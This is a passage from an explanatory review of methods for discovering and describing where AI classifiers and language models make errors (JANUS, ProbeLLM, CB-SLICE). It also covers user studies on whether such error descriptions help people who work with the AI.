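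The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. Half needed a long chain of lookups, a difficulty the researchers had added to test whether JANUS would find it. The model got 65 percent of those wrong and 7.5 percent of the rest. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which also involved long chains.

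Someone who knows the chain length can therefore narrow 52 of the 58 errors down to the 80 long-chain questions, but can't tell which 28 of those questions the model will get right. In the variance formula, chain length accounts for 0.083 of the total variance of 0.231, or 36 percent of the uncertainty about errors. The remaining 64 percent could come from other features or from noise.

On samples from two public tests, JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties it examined, but this is weak evidence that the errors had no pattern. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS detected a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10 percent of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points in one sample and 46 in the other for JANUS to detect it 80 percent of the time. Repantis and colleagues found that standard statistical tests, with the same check on held-out questions,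 gave similar results without decoys.

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new test questions instead of relying on a fixed set. It alternates between unfamiliar topics and small variations on questions that the tested model has already failed. It then groups the failures and describes each group by comparing failures at its edge with the most similar questions that the model got right, which helps to show where the problem stops. Huang and colleagues note that a group may still mix several causes or reflect a coincidence. The failure rates also do not represent ordinary use, because the tool looks for questions the model will fail. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, was wrong on 47 percent of the questions developed from MMLU.

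Even a description that predicts errors well may name the wrong cause. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that many tools get their explanations from a separate language model, which has no access to how the classifier reached its answer. Their tool works with classifiers that first estimate concepts a person can understand, such as whether a skin lesion is asymmetrical, and use only those estimates to choose a diagnosis. It changes one concept at a time and measures how much the diagnosis changes, then groups errors that involve the same mistaken concepts. This ties the explanation to the classifier's own calculation, but the method works only for classifiers built this way. It also can't explain errors that remain when every concept estimate is right, as some will if the concepts don't determine the diagnosis.

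### Whether the descriptions help users

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces the teaching system that helped people who worked with an image-recognition model but not those who answered MMLU questions. The system improves each description by looking for counterexamples. If it has described some pictures as "highways at night" and then finds a similar picture outside the group that shows heavy traffic, it adds that the highways are uncongested. People who learned these rules were 5.2 percent more accurate at spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs with the model's help than people who had no training.

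The rules may have helped without being especially accurate. When the researchers planted known groups of errors in artificial tests, the program recovered them poorly, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Stringham and colleagues got mixed results when they showed a describing program the failed model's written reasoning as well as its wrong answers. Where the reasoning made the descriptions worse, the program tended to describe the problems as complex or multi-step instead of naming the skill involved.

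Accurate descriptions of an AI's errors don't always help people who use it. Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people for three tasks and simulated the AI's answers, so they knew where its errors were. Some participants saw a warning whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. In two of the tasks, identifying birds and detecting fake hotel reviews, these participants were more accurate than people working without AI. But their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher in any of the three tasks than that of people who had the AI without the warnings.

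The warnings helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the warnings removed that harm. Participants could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew not to trust the AI. With fake reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the cases they covered. The AI was right about only 20 percent of the reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since each review was either genuine or fake, a participant who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right 80 percent of the time.
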